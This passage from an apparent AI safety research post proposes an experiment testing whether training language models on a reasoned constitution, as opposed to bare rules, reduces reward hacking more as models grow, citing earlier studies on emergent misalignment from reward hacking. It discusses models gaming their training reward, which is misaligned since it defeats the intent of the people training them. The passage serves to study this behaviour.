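Khursheed and colleagues used one size of one model, so we cannot tell from their results whether reasons matter more or less as models grow. A suitable test would train several sizes from the same family on a bare list of rules, a reasoned constitution and a contradictory one. The documents should be similar in length, because the study's value-grounded constitution was much longer than its bare rules. Researchers would also have to check that every model had learned its constitution before the reward hacking began. Hacking cannot remove a motive that a model never learned, and Baines and colleagues found that their documents had no effect on a 4-billion-parameter model.

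Researchers should compare the models at equal KL divergence and at equal proxy reward, rather than after equal numbers of training steps, and include a control trained on similar tasks without loopholes. They would need to repeat the whole process, including the constitution training, several times for each combination of model size and constitution. With four runs of each constitution, all the reasoned models would hack less than all the bare-rules models one time in 70 even if the reasons had no effect.

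Some of the groundwork exists. The UK AI Security Institute has trained models with 7, 20, 32 and 120 billion parameters to reward-hack, including both sizes of gpt-oss. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, by Golechha, Black and Bloom, comes with code and some of the trained models. If fragmentation becomes more dangerous with scale, the gap in hacking between models given only rules and models also given reasons should widen with model size. A constant gap would mean reasons help, but it would not support the claim about scaling.
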